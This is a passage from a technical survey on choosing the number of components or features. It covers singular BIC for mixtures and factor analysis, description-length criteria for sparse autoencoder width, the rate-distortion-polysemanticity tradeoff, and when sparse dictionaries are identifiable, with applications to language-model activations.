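Drton and Plummer solve this problem by averaging over the possibilities. Let L̂₁ and L̂₂ be the highest likelihoods of the models with one and two components. The one-component model is regular and has one parameter, so its score is S₁ = L̂₁N^(−1/2). The marginal likelihood of the two-component model is about T₁ = L̂₂N^(−3/4) if one component is true, and T₂ = L̂₂N^(−3/2) if two are. Its score S₂ is the average of these two values, weighted by the scores of the corresponding models:

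S₂ = (S₁T₁ + S₂T₂)/(S₁ + S₂).

The unknown S₂ is on both sides, but the equation is quadratic and has exactly one positive solution. With more components, the analyst solves such an equation for each model in turn, starting with the smallest. The singular BIC is the logarithm of the score, and the analyst selects the model with the highest value. For regular models, the singular BIC reduces to the ordinary BIC, up to the factor of −2.

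In this example, the two-component model is preferred if the average of T₁ and T₂ exceeds S₁. At N = 1,000, this happens when the second component raises the log-likelihood by more than 2.4 units, whereas BIC requires 6.9.

Drton and Plummer tested singular BIC on mixtures of four binomial distributions with equal weights, 30 trials each and success probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They drew 200 samples of each size, N = 50, 200 and 500. The exact learning coefficients of these mixtures are not all known, so they tried two upper bounds, each giving a version of singular BIC. For a five-component model of data from four components, the looser bound is 4 and the tighter one is 3.75, compared with the P/2 = 4.5 that BIC uses. Both versions of singular BIC found the four components at smaller sample sizes than BIC, and the version with the tighter bound did best.

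They also simulated eight yes-or-no answers from people who belong to four hidden classes. The table gives the percentage of samples in which each criterion selected four classes. In the unequal case, the largest class contains 71% of the people and the smallest 5%.

| N | BIC, equal classes | Singular BIC, equal classes | BIC, unequal classes | Singular BIC, unequal classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
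| 100 | 53 | 96 | 0 | 32 |
| 200 | 98 | 96 | 4 | 53 |
| 500 | 100 | 97 | 47 | 98 |

Singular BIC does much better in small samples and when some classes are rare. When there is plenty of data and the classes are equal in size, it does slightly worse because it occasionally selects a fifth class.

These results depend on the prior, which analysts can ignore when they use ordinary BIC. The figures in the table come from a prior that discourages class weights close to zero. When Drton and Plummer used a uniform prior on the weights, the criterion nearly always selected six classes, the largest number allowed. Under that prior, a surplus class can have almost no weight, and its eight answer probabilities can then take any value. The criterion penalizes such a class by at most ½ log N, whereas BIC penalizes it by 4.5 log N. Drton and Plummer therefore advise against the uniform prior as a default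 when each component has several parameters.

The method also needs learning coefficients, or at least bounds on them, which mathematicians have to derive separately for each family. Wang and Yang note that even for Gaussian mixtures the values are not completely known. They propose maximizing a lower bound on the marginal likelihood that a standard fitting algorithm already computes. They prove that this selects the right number of components with probability approaching one, provided the data come from a mixture of the assumed family and the parameters stay within a bounded region.

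For factor analysis, the coefficients are now known. This model resembles the one for counting sources in white noise, but each coordinate has its own noise variance. Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, proved that if the model has q factors and the data come from q₀ ≤ q factors, then

ℓ = [d(q + 2) + q₀(d − q + 1)]/4,

except for special covariance matrices. The model's dimension is P = d(q + 1) − q(q − 1)/2, and when q = q₀ the formula gives P/2, as it should. Adding one surplus factor to the correct model raises ℓ by (d − q₀)/4, which is exactly half the increase in P/2. BIC therefore charges twice as much as it should for that factor.

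Drton and Plummer had used coefficients from this work, before it was finished, on 143 observations of six exchange rates. If two factors are true, BIC's penalty for adding a third is 9.9 units, while the formula gives 5.0. Full Bayesian calculations gave two factors a probability of 88% or 98%, depending on the prior. Drton and Plummer found that BIC overstated this probability and that singular BIC came closer to it.

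### Components of the wrong shape

All these guarantees assume that the data come from a finite mixture of the chosen family. Cai and colleagues studied Bayesian analysis with a prior on the number of components when this assumption fails. They proved that if the true distribution is not a finite mixture of the family, but such mixtures can approximate it arbitrarily closely, then the posterior probability of any fixed number of components goes to zero as N grows. This holds however small the misspecification is, provided that the prior gives some probability to the close approximations and the family meets mild conditions, which Gaussians in any number of dimensions do.

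The proof has two steps. First, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on mixtures ever closer to the true distribution. Second, for any fixed q, mixtures with at most q components can't come arbitrarily close to it. If they could, some sequence of them would converge to the true distribution. The conditions prevent components from becoming infinitely flat or infinitely narrow, so the true distribution would itself be a mixture of at most q components, which it is not. The posterior probability of at most q components therefore goes to zero as data accumulate.

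BIC behaves the same way, because a fixed gain per observation produces a total gain proportional to N, while the penalty grows only with log N. Suppose an additional one-dimensional Gaussian, with three parameters, raises the log-likelihood by only 0.001 per observation. BIC rejects it with 10,000 observations but accepts it with 15,000.

The Laplace distribution shows what the additional components do. It has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and it is equivalent to a mixture of infinitely many Gaussians with the same centre and different variances. Cai and colleagues fitted Gaussian mixtures to samples of 50 to 10,000 points. The posterior concentrated on the right number of components when the data came from one or two Gaussians. When the data came from one or two Laplace distributions, the number kept growing with the sample size, although a person looking at a histogram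 would see one or two clusters. It also kept growing when the data came from two Gaussians with 1% of the points replaced by Laplace noise.

The same pattern appeared in real data. One data set records the activity of 558 genes in 3,008 cells from the cortex and hippocampus of mice, and biologists have sorted the cells into types. With a random subset of 100 cells, the posterior favoured the known number of types. With larger subsets, it favoured increasingly higher numbers. At each size the posterior was concentrated on a narrow range, so a researcher with only one data set would have had no warning that the number depended on the sample size. Data on human lung tissue gave the same result. Setting an upper limit on the number of components doesn't help, because the posterior then typically concentrates at the limit.

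BIC can work very well when the model is nearly right. Lu, Malott and colleagues (2026), in *Mixtures of spatial factor analyzers for tensor-variate data*, simulated 100 data sets from a mixture of four components with four factors each. Each data set had 1,000 observations of 1,000 numbers. They fitted models with three, four or five components and three, four or five factors. BIC selected four components in all 100 data sets, and in 95 it also selected four factors. The test was favourable, since the components had very different means and there were only nine candidate models. The fitted model was not exactly right, because it used flexible curves to approximate how correlation fades with distance, but with 1,000 observations this error was presumably too small to justify a fifth component.

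### Mixtures fitted to language models

Shafran and colleagues fitted mixtures of factor analyzers, in which each region has its own factors, to activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained twelve mixtures, covering two layers of each model and three sizes (about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions), with 100 million activations for each. They compared the three sizes but did not use an information criterion to choose the number of regions. They describe using ten directions per region as a practical tradeoff between capturing the main local variation and keeping training manageable.

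Adding regions improved the reconstruction of activations, but with diminishing returns. As the number of regions increased, the mean squared error on held-out text fell from 1.098 to 0.896 to 0.800 in layer 6 of Gemma, and from 0.064 to 0.051 to 0.045 in layer 22 of Llama. Shafran and colleagues also tested steering, which means pushing an activation towards the centre of a region so that the model writes about that region's theme. They found that larger mixtures did not consistently improve steering, and suggest that additional regions may mostly split broad concepts into narrower ones.

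Their study of neighbouring regions supports this. For 670 regions from the mixtures with 8,000, they asked a language model whether the three nearest regions shared its theme. In 61% of cases at least one did, and in 20% all three did. A theme such as emotions extends over several regions, including ones for happiness and surprise. Several Gaussians thus cover one curved or irregular shape, much as they cover one Laplace distribution. The number of regions then measures how finely the mixture divides the space, not how many concepts there are.

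The useful number of regions also depends on the task. Shafran and colleagues trained smaller mixtures to locate the part of an activation that carries a specific piece of information. For facts about cities, such as the country or continent, a single factor analyzer did as well as a mixture. For tracking which answer a model will choose in a multiple-choice question, a single factor analyzer reached 35% accuracy on Gemma, while the mixture reached 80%.

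### What BIC would charge for another region

Activations of Llama-3.1-8B have d = 4,096 coordinates. A new region has 4,096 numbers for its centre, 40,960 for its ten directions and one for its weight. We subtract 45 because rotating the directions doesn't change the model, which leaves 45,012 parameters. All regions share the same noise variances, so a new region adds none. The BIC penalty is ½ log N per parameter, or 9.21 nats for N = 100 million activations (a nat is one unit of natural log-likelihood). A new region therefore adds about 415,000 nats to the penalty, or 0.004 nats per activation.

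However, a new region mostly improves the fit of the activations it takes over, so the gain needed on each of them is larger. With 32,000 regions, an average region contains about 3,100 activations. A new region of that size must gain about 133 nats on each activation, or 0.03 nats per coordinate, which it can do by reducing their unexplained variance by about 6%. The required gain per activation falls to 0.4 nats for a region that contains 1% of all activations, and rises to more than 4,000 nats for one that contains a hundred activations.

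The reconstruction errors give a rough estimate of how BIC would compare the larger mixtures. For Llama, going from 8,000 to 32,000 regions adds a penalty of about 100 nats per activation. If the remainder were equally variable in every coordinate, the lower error in layer 22 would raise the log-likelihood by about (4,096/2) log(0.051/0.045), or 256 nats per activation, so BIC would choose 32,000 regions. For layer 18 of Gemma, which has 2,304 coordinates, the error fell from 4.678 to 4.477. The same calculation gives a gain of 51 nats and a penalty of 56, nearly a tie. With a billion activations from the same model instead of 100 million, the penalty would drop to about 6 nats, and BIC would clearly choose the larger mixture.

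With data sets of this size, BIC would therefore favor adding nearly any region that improves the fit for a sizeable share of the activations. Correcting for singularity lowers the penalty further. Under a uniform prior on the weights, a completely superfluous region can have almost no weight, which leaves its other parameters unconstrained. As with the hidden classes, the penalty for such a region is at most ½ log N, or about 9 nats instead of 415,000.

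BIC also requires the highest likelihood each model can reach, and training may not find it. Shafran and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the starting values. Completely random values often led to a lower likelihood, and the average distance between the final centres ranged from 72 to 144. A difference in BIC between two mixtures could therefore come from the starting values as well as the number of regions.

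On the other hand, the calculation overstates the evidence for new regions by treating the 100 million activations as independent. Neighbouring tokens come from the same document and share its topic, style and vocabulary. A region that fits the peculiarities of one long document can therefore improve the likelihood of thousands of activations at once, even though they amount to a single example. If the N activations contain only as much information as N/c independent observations, the evidence for a new region is c times weaker than the likelihood suggests, while the penalty hardly changes. With c = 100, the required gain would rise from 0.004 to about 0.3 nats per activation, and BIC would reject many regions that it now accepts. If c stays fixed as N grows, the number of regions would still increase, but later.

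## Description length as a criterion for dictionary width and sparsity

A mixture model assigns a probability to every activation, so an analyst can compute its BIC. An SAE produces only a code and a reconstruction, and its loss doesn't show how much extra error is worth accepting for a narrower dictionary or a sparser code. Description length measures error, dictionary width and sparsity in bits, so they can be compared. Unlike the two-part code behind BIC, it has to include the SAE's code for each activation as well as the parameters.

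### What the sender has to transmit

Suppose the receiver knows that activations have the form x = Dz + b + ε but knows none of the numbers. The sender transmits the atoms once, then three things for each activation:

total bits = atoms + sum over activations of (which latents are active + their values + the residual).

The atoms contain dm numbers. As in the derivation of BIC, N observations justify about ½ log₂ N bits for each.

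The sender needs log₂ C(m, k) bits to identify which k of the m latents are active, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from m. Each active latent takes another B bits for its value, where B depends on how coarsely the sender rounds. If the residual is Gaussian with the same variance in all d coordinates, halving that variance saves half a bit per coordinate.

A wider dictionary has more atoms to send, and identifying each active latent takes more bits. But it may need fewer active latents or leave a smaller residual. The best width minimizes the total description length.

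### Learning a dictionary by shortening the message

Ramírez and Sapiro applied this idea to small patches of grey-scale images in *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle* (2010) and developed it fully in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011). Each patch has 8 × 8 pixels, so d = 64.

Their code has a part for each term of the sum. The sender states how many of the m atoms are active (log₂ m bits), which k they are (log₂ C(m, k) bits), and the sign (one bit) and size of each coefficient. They assume the sizes follow an exponential distribution and average over its unknown scale, so the analyst doesn't have to set it. They model the residual as Gaussian noise plus a heavy-tailed Laplace error, because some of the residual comes from the model being wrong. To encode the dictionary, they round the entries of the atoms to steps of 1/√N. They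 shorten this code by predicting each pixel of an atom from its neighbours and sending only the prediction errors.

To encode a patch, the algorithm starts with no active atoms. At each step it makes the change to a single coefficient that shortens the message most, and it stops when no such change shortens the message further. The number of active atoms, k, therefore varies between patches and is not set by the analyst.

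Ramírez and Sapiro choose the number of atoms with either a forward or a backward search. The forward search starts with an empty dictionary, adds an atom along the main direction of the current residuals, refits everything and stops when the total description length no longer falls. The backward search starts with a large dictionary and removes the least used atoms for as long as this reduces the description length. On a large collection of photographs, the backward search started with 256 atoms and kept 250. The resulting code used 4.1 bits per pixel on test images, compared with 8 for the raw data. In the earlier paper, they started with 512 atoms for a single photograph and kept 200.

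The two searches can give very different dictionary sizes. On a standard test image of boats, the backward search ended with 170 atoms and 5.13 bits per pixel. The forward search ended with 34 atoms and 5.19 bits, and a faster version of it with 20 atoms and 5.22 bits. The largest dictionary has more than eight times as many atoms as the smallest, but its message is less than 2% shorter. The choice of dictionary therefore hardly matters for compression, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to read the atoms as features, because the number found depended more on where the search started than on any sharp minimum in description length.

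Xing, Xie and Zhong (2021), in *Model-based Sparse Coding beyond Gaussian Independent Model*, apply BIC to sparse coding, but they fix the number of atoms in advance and use BIC only to choose how many may be active at once. In the simplest version of their model, the parameters are the dm entries of the dictionary, two more for each signal, and each signal's active coefficients in every combination of atoms that the model retains. For brain scans and a dictionary of 100 atoms, BIC selected five active atoms. The standard derivation of BIC doesn't cover this parameter count, because it assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as N grows, and here each new signal adds its own coefficients.

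### The proposal for sparse autoencoders

A May 2023 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, suggested defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations". It measured simplicity by the total information in the codes and the dictionary. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) appears to have been the first paper to turn this idea into a procedure for choosing the width and L0 of an SAE.

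In their method, the analyst sets a tolerance, the largest acceptable error, instead of having the sender transmit a residual. This error can be the reconstruction error or the increase in the language model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The analyst trains SAEs of various widths and sparsities that meet the tolerance, rounds their latents as coarsely as it allows, and picks the SAE whose codes have the shortest description length.

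For a quick estimate, Ayonrinde and colleagues use

description length ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ m),

which charges each active latent B bits for its value and log₂ m bits for its position in the dictionary. They apply it to GPT-2, an early language model with d = 768. An open-source SAE for layer 8 has about 25,000 atoms and an L0 of 65. With 7 bits per value, its codes take 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 coordinates directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits.

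A one-hot code is the other extreme. Its dictionary has an atom for every possible text of 128 tokens, and only one latent is active. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so identifying an atom takes 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues put the total at 13,993 bits, which is 1,999 multiplied by 7, but their formula adds the 7 bits for the value, which gives about 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest code, but it explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes lose nothing except by rounding.

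Their one experiment that varies the width uses MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with many combinations of width and L0, all with a mean squared error of about 0.015 on test images, and rounded the latents to about 5 bits. Three regimes appeared:

- Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments or points that could belong to many digits. Most of their description length went on the values of the many active latents.
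- Wide SAEs with a low L0 learned atoms that looked like whole digits from the data set. Naming the active atoms made their codes long.
- The shortest codes came from SAEs between these extremes, whose atoms resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

Strokes are a sensible way to describe digits, so the result is encouraging, but it was judged by eye on one small data set at one tolerance. Nobody knows the true features of MNIST, so the experiment can't show that the method recovers them. The GPT-2 calculation compares one existing SAE with two extremes and doesn't select a width.

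### When splitting a feature shortens the code

As with the coloured shapes, minimizing L0 favours a dictionary with a separate atom for a combination of features. Ayonrinde and colleagues use a small example to show that minimizing description length does not. Suppose two features, A and B, are each present or absent. One dictionary has an atom for each feature, and both latents are active when both features are present. Another has three atoms, for A alone, B alone and both together, so at most one latent is active at a time. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly.

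A latent that is active with probability p costs on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. If A and B each have probability 0.1 and are independent, they occur together with probability 0.01. Two latents cost 2 × H(0.1) = 0.938 bits. Three latents cost 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954 bits. The three-atom dictionary has the lower L0 and the longer code. If A and B instead occur together with probability 0.08, each occurs alone with probability only 0.02, and three latents cost 2 × H(0.02) + H(0.08) = 0.685 bits.

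| | Together 1% of the time | Together 8% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| L0, two atoms | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| L0, three atoms | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Bits, two atoms | **0.938** | 0.938 |
| Bits, three atoms | 0.954 | **0.685** |

The change happens when the features occur together about 2.5% of the time, two and a half times as often as expected by chance. Below that threshold, the shortest code keeps the two features separate.

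This result depends on coding each latent separately. A sender who coded the latents jointly would need only the entropy of the four possible cases (neither, A alone, B alone, both). Each case has exactly one code in either dictionary, so the entropy is the same for both, 0.938 bits in the first column and 0.680 in the second, and the dictionaries would tie apart from the bits needed to describe the third atom. Ayonrinde and colleagues code latents separately because people interpret them one at a time, so an explanation should be the sum of its parts. The preference for one dictionary over the other therefore depends on this requirement about interpretation, not on compression alone.

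In the second example, the shorter code is less sparse. Every bird is an animal, and a standard SAE can represent this with one atom for birds and another for all other animals. A hierarchical code first records whether an animal is present and, if so, whether it is a bird. If animals occur 10% of the time and half of them are birds, the standard code takes 0.573 bits and the hierarchical code 0.569, while L0 rises from 0.10 to 0.15. The hierarchical code is always shorter, but here it saves less than 1%, so on real activations a small error in estimating the entropies could hide the difference.

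### What happens to the cost of the atoms

Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the atoms out of the calculation because the sender transmits them only once, and with enough data the codes account for most of the bits. This is a good approximation for an ordinary SAE. At 7 bits per number, the 25,000 atoms for GPT-2 take 25,000 × 768 × 7, or about 134 million bits. Over 100 million tokens, that is 1.3 bits per token, compared with 1,405 for the codes.

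A wider dictionary therefore lengthens the description almost entirely because identifying each active latent takes more bits. Doubling the width to 50,000 adds one bit per active latent, or 65 bits per token. The wider SAE gives a shorter message only if it reaches the same error with an L0 of about 62 or less.

Unlike BIC's penalty per observation, this penalty doesn't shrink as the number of observations N grows. With a fixed tolerance, the chosen width can therefore level off, whereas BIC keeps adding regions to a misspecified mixture.

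The approximation fails when the number of atoms grows with the data. The one-hot code for GPT-2 has a long description only because its dictionary covers every possible text. Suppose the dictionary instead has one atom for each of the 100 million activations in the sample. Identifying an atom then takes 27 bits and encoding its value takes 7, so the formula gives 34 bits per token, far fewer than for the SAE, even though the code only memorizes the sample. Counting the bits needed to describe the atoms corrects this, because each atom takes 5,376 bits and is used for only one activation. Measuring error on held-out data, as in the MNIST experiment, also protects against memorization.

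### Dependence on the tolerance and the code

Omitting a rare feature adds little to the mean squared error. If the tolerance is at all above the lowest achievable error, an analyst can therefore drop some sufficiently rare features, which shortens the code. Two analysts with different tolerances can both apply the criterion correctly and still select different widths for the same network.

Ramírez and Sapiro avoid this choice by including the bits needed to encode the residual in the description length. The same could be done for GPT-2, and the analyst would no longer need a tolerance. If the residual were Gaussian and equally variable in every coordinate, halving its variance would save 768/2 = 384 bits per token, enough to encode about 18 more active latents at 21.6 bits each. However, the residual of an SAE is unlikely to be that simple, and some of the bits would encode details of the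 activations that the network may never use.

The choice of code can also reverse a close comparison between dictionaries. The formula L0 × (B + log₂ m) describes an ordered list of active latents, but their order carries no information. Encoding the number of active latents and then which ones they are, as Ramírez and Sapiro do, reduces the GPT-2 figure from 1,405 bits to about 1,117 if exactly 65 latents are active. With this code, a dictionary of 50,000 atoms needs an L0 of about 61, instead of 62, to give a shorter description than the one with 25,000.

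A different kind of dictionary can change the description length much more. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) groups atoms into blocks that switch on together, so the sender names a block instead of its individual atoms. Naming four atoms out of 25,000 separately takes about 58 bits, while naming one block out of 6,250 takes under 13. On activations from DINOv3, an image model, the block dictionaries needed fewer bits than an ordinary SAE with the same level of error, at every width and sparsity tested. Blocks of two to four atoms gave the shortest descriptions, and the best block size fell as the dictionary widened. Description length can therefore be used to compare kinds of model as well as widths, and the best width for single atoms need not be the best for blocks.

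### Good compression can mix concepts

A short code is useful for interpretability only if its atoms are monosemantic, meaning that each corresponds to a single concept. Polysemantic atoms mix several concepts. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) study how much compression an SAE has to give up to keep its atoms monosemantic.

They use three quantities. The rate R is the average number of active latents, which is L0. The distortion D is the mean squared error. Polysemanticity is one minus the squared cosine of the angle between each atom and the nearest true concept, averaged over the atoms. It is zero if every atom points along a single concept. In the A-and-B example, if the two features are perpendicular, the two-atom dictionary scores zero. The three-atom dictionary scores 1/6, because the atom for A and B together lies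 halfway between the two concepts.

Their first theorem says that requiring purer atoms can never lower the best achievable rate at a given distortion, or the best distortion at a given rate. This follows directly from the definitions, since a stricter requirement leaves fewer SAEs to choose from. To find the size of the loss, they assume that the concepts are perpendicular, that each is either absent or present at strength one, and that every atom is a plain sum of concepts. A monosemantic SAE then satisfies

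D + R = average number of concepts present.

Each concept the SAE represents adds one active latent whenever it occurs, and each concept it omits adds one unit of squared error.

A mixed atom can do better than this. Suppose A and B occur together 8% of the time and each occurs alone 2% of the time, and the dictionary has room for only one atom for them. An atom for B alone gives R = 0.10 and D = 0.10. An atom for A + B, active only when both are present, gives R = 0.08 and D = 0.04. If the features are independent, so that they occur together only 1% of the time, the mixed atom has a distortion of 0.18 and the atom for B is better. Under Mencattini and colleagues' condition for three concepts and two atoms, when the SAE may use both atoms at once, the mixed atom has the lower error if A is present in more than half of the activations that contain B.

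They emphasize that this condition concerns how often concepts occur together, not whether they are correlated. For example, two independent concepts that are each present 60% of the time would satisfy it. The distinction matters less for sparse features, because if A is present in under half of all activations but in over half of those that contain B, the two are positively correlated.

They also trained TopK SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, varying k from 1 to 8 and adding a penalty for mixed atoms, with seven random seeds. Purer atoms came with a higher rate or a higher error, as the theory predicts. Twenty concepts cannot all be perpendicular in six dimensions, so the pattern holds somewhat beyond the assumptions of the proofs, at least on artificial data with known concepts.

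Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without raising the rate or distortion requires different training data, because no change of architecture or optimizer removes the tradeoff. However, their rate counts active latents and omits the bits needed to identify them. By that measure, the three-atom dictionary for A and B is always better than the pure two-atom one. When those bits are included, the pure dictionary is better if the features seldom occur together. Description length therefore removes some of the incentive to mix concepts, but the shortest code still includes the mixed atom when the features often occur together.

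They also used the tradeoff to check existing measures of interpretability. They argued that a good measure should score atoms as purer in SAEs with a higher rate and a higher distortion, and tested this on published SAEs for Google's Gemma. The measure in which a language model judges explanations of the latents contradicted this prediction in 89% of comparisons between TopK SAEs. The best measure contradicted it in 35%, where chance would give 50%. But even an accurate measure could fail this test, because the theorem is about the purest SAE possible at each rate and distortion, and nobody trained these SAEs to be as pure as possible.

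### An effective number of features

Instead of choosing a width, one can train a wide SAE and ask how many of its latents do most of the work. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, add up the size of each latent over a sample of activations and divide by the total for all latents. This gives each latent a share pᵢ. The effective number of features is

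F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

the exponential of the entropy of the shares. If m latents have equal shares, F = m. If three latents have shares of ½, ¼ and ¼, F is 2.83. Ecologists use the same formula to count species in a way that gives rare ones less weight.

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons the layer would need to represent its features without interference. They tested it on 100 toy networks that each compressed 20 features into five neurons. The values of F they obtained from SAEs with 40 atoms had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values computed from the networks' own weights. This shows that F can rank networks by how much superposition they contain, but not that the count itself is right.

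Small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences provide further support. F settled at about 12 for reversing and 10 for sorting. When Bereska and colleagues compressed the networks to fewer dimensions than F, performance fell and eventually collapsed. These tasks have few sparse features, so there was little opportunity for superposition.

F depends on how the analyst trains the SAE. On networks with 64 hidden neurons, Bereska and colleagues varied the dictionary width from 32 to 1,024 atoms. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the width increased. With λ = 0.01 it kept rising, which they attribute to feature splitting. With λ = 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether. The formula does not correct for splitting, so if every latent splits into two that are each used half as much, F doubles even though the network is unchanged.

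F is much lower than a plain count of active latents in the first MLP layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model. In the layer labelled MLP 1, about 21,000 latents were active at least once, while Bereska and colleagues report an F of 5,600 in their text and 10,000 in a figure caption. Neither value of F is a recommended width, because a dictionary that small would have to drop thousands of active latents, and rare latents add almost nothing to F even if the network relies on them. Bereska and colleagues advise using F to compare networks under identical SAE settings, not as a literal count of features.

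## When a sparse dictionary is unique

Gaussian models determine the sources only up to a rotation. Independent component analysis (ICA) removes this ambiguity by assuming that the sources are independent and not Gaussian. Sparsity can also make a dictionary unique, even if the dictionary has more atoms than dimensions and its features are not independent. The theorems that prove this require either far more data than anyone has or assumptions that activations may not meet.

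### Independent sources

ICA uses the same model as in counting signals, x = As, but without the noise. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) describes ICA as an extension of principal component analysis (PCA). PCA makes the components uncorrelated but not fully independent, and it always returns perpendicular directions.

Suppose two independent sources s₁ and s₂ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Rotating them by 45° gives (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₂ − s₁)/√2. These are uncorrelated and have variance one, so their covariance is the same as that of the original sources. But they are not independent, because one is zero exactly when the other is not, so requiring independence rules out the rotation. If s₁ and s₂ were Gaussian with equal variances, the rotated versions would also be independent, and this requirement would not rule them out.

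Comon proved that if A is square and invertible, the data determine A up to the order and scale of its columns if and only if at most one source is Gaussian (as stated in Wang and Seigal, 2024, *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*). The proof uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem: if two sums of independent variables are themselves independent, every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian.

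Suppose the same data can also be written as A′s′, where the sources s′ are independent. Then s′ = Cs, where C = A′⁻¹A. Unless C only reorders and rescales the sources, one of its columns has at least two nonzero entries, so some source sⱼ contributes to two of the new sources. Those two new sources are independent, so sⱼ must be Gaussian. If sⱼ is the only Gaussian source, each of the others contributes to only one new source. The two new sources then share only sⱼ, so they are correlated, which contradicts their independence.

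The result partly extends to more sources than dimensions. Wang and Seigal note that if no source is Gaussian, A is identifiable as long as no two of its columns are parallel. They show that with one Gaussian source, almost every A is identifiable for up to d(d − 1)/2 sources, and that this fails once the number exceeds d(d − 1)/2 + 1. For d = 512 the limit is 130,816, slightly less than the 131,072 atoms in the widest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues. Above this limit, only the direction of the Gaussian source may be unidentifiable.

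However, with more sources than dimensions, knowing A is no longer enough to recover the sources of a given activation. Independence is also a poor assumption for features of text, since features such as Wimbledon and tennis tend to occur together. Sparsity helps with both problems.

### Codes for a known dictionary

Suppose first that the analyst knows the dictionary D and wants the code z of an activation x = Dz. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) defines the spark of D as the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. A code is k-sparse if it has at most k nonzero entries. If two different k-sparse codes gave the same activation, D would map their difference to zero. That difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, so some set of at most 2k atoms would be linearly dependent. This is impossible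 if 2k is less than the spark. Under this condition, called the spark condition, an activation has at most one k-sparse code.

For example, suppose two dictionaries in four dimensions each have five atoms, four of which are the coordinate vectors e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄. In the first dictionary, the fifth atom is v = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, and any four atoms are independent. In the second, the fifth atom is w = (1, 1, 1, 0)/√3, which is a combination of e₁, e₂ and e₃. The activation e₁ + e₂ can therefore also be written in the second dictionary as √3w − e₃, which also has two active atoms.

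| | Fifth atom v | Fifth atom w |
|---|---|---|
| Spark | 5 | 4 |
| Largest k with unique codes | 2 | 1 |
| Mutual coherence μ | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Largest k that μ guarantees | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest ‖Dz‖²/‖z‖² with four active atoms | 0.13 | 0 |

The spark is hard to compute for a large dictionary because it requires a search through sets of atoms. Mutual coherence, μ, is much easier to compute because it is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. Bruckstein and colleagues show that the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, so codes are unique if k < ½(1 + 1/μ). Below this limit, minimizing the L1 penalty finds the code exactly, and so does a greedy algorithm that adds one atom at a time. But the guarantee is conservative, and it does not distinguish between the two dictionaries in the table.

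The last row of the table concerns restricted isometry. The restricted isometry constant δ for s atoms is the smallest number for which

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

holds for every code with at most s active atoms. The spark condition requires only that ‖Dz‖ never be zero for s = 2k, unless z is zero. A δ well below one also protects the codes against noise. With v as the fifth atom, δ is 0.87 for four atoms. If the reconstructions from two 2-sparse codes differ by 0.1, the codes can therefore differ by up to 0.1/√0.13, or about 0.27. *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing*, a survey, names coherence and restricted isometry as the two usual grounds for trusting L1 minimization to find the sparsest code.

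In higher dimensions the conditions differ much more. With d = 512, m = 4,096 and k = 40, a dictionary D with independent Gaussian entries has spark d + 1 = 513 with probability one, so codes with up to 256 active atoms are unique. The coherence of any dictionary of this size is at least √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))) ≈ 0.041, so the coherence condition can guarantee uniqueness for at most 12 active atoms. Restricted isometry lies between the two. Random dictionaries usually satisfy it if d is at least a constant times k log(m/k). Here k log(m/k) is about 185, so whether d = 512 is large enough depends on the constant.

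### When the dictionary is unknown

Even if the codes are unique given D, a different dictionary might have unique codes of its own and fit the same activations. *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) gives conditions that rule this out when there is no noise. The dictionary must satisfy the spark condition, and each of the C(m, k) possible supports must occur in at least k + 1 samples. Any k + 1 samples with the same support must span exactly k dimensions, and any k + 1 samples that don't all share a support must span k + 1 dimensions. Every dictionary that satisfies these conditions and fits the data then equals D up to order and scale.

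The last condition prevents samples with different supports from lying in the same k-dimensional subspace by coincidence. Cohen and Gillis (2018) concede in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* that this condition is rarely restrictive in practice, but object that it "basically means that uniqueness is assumed from the start".

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, removed the assumptions about the competing dictionary. Suppose D satisfies the spark condition and each support occurs in k·C(m, k) samples, any k of which have linearly independent codes. Then any dictionary D′ with m atoms that reproduces every sample with a k-sparse code equals D up to order and scale, and its codes match the original codes in the same way. If the latents are drawn at random, k + 1 samples per support are enough with probability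 one.

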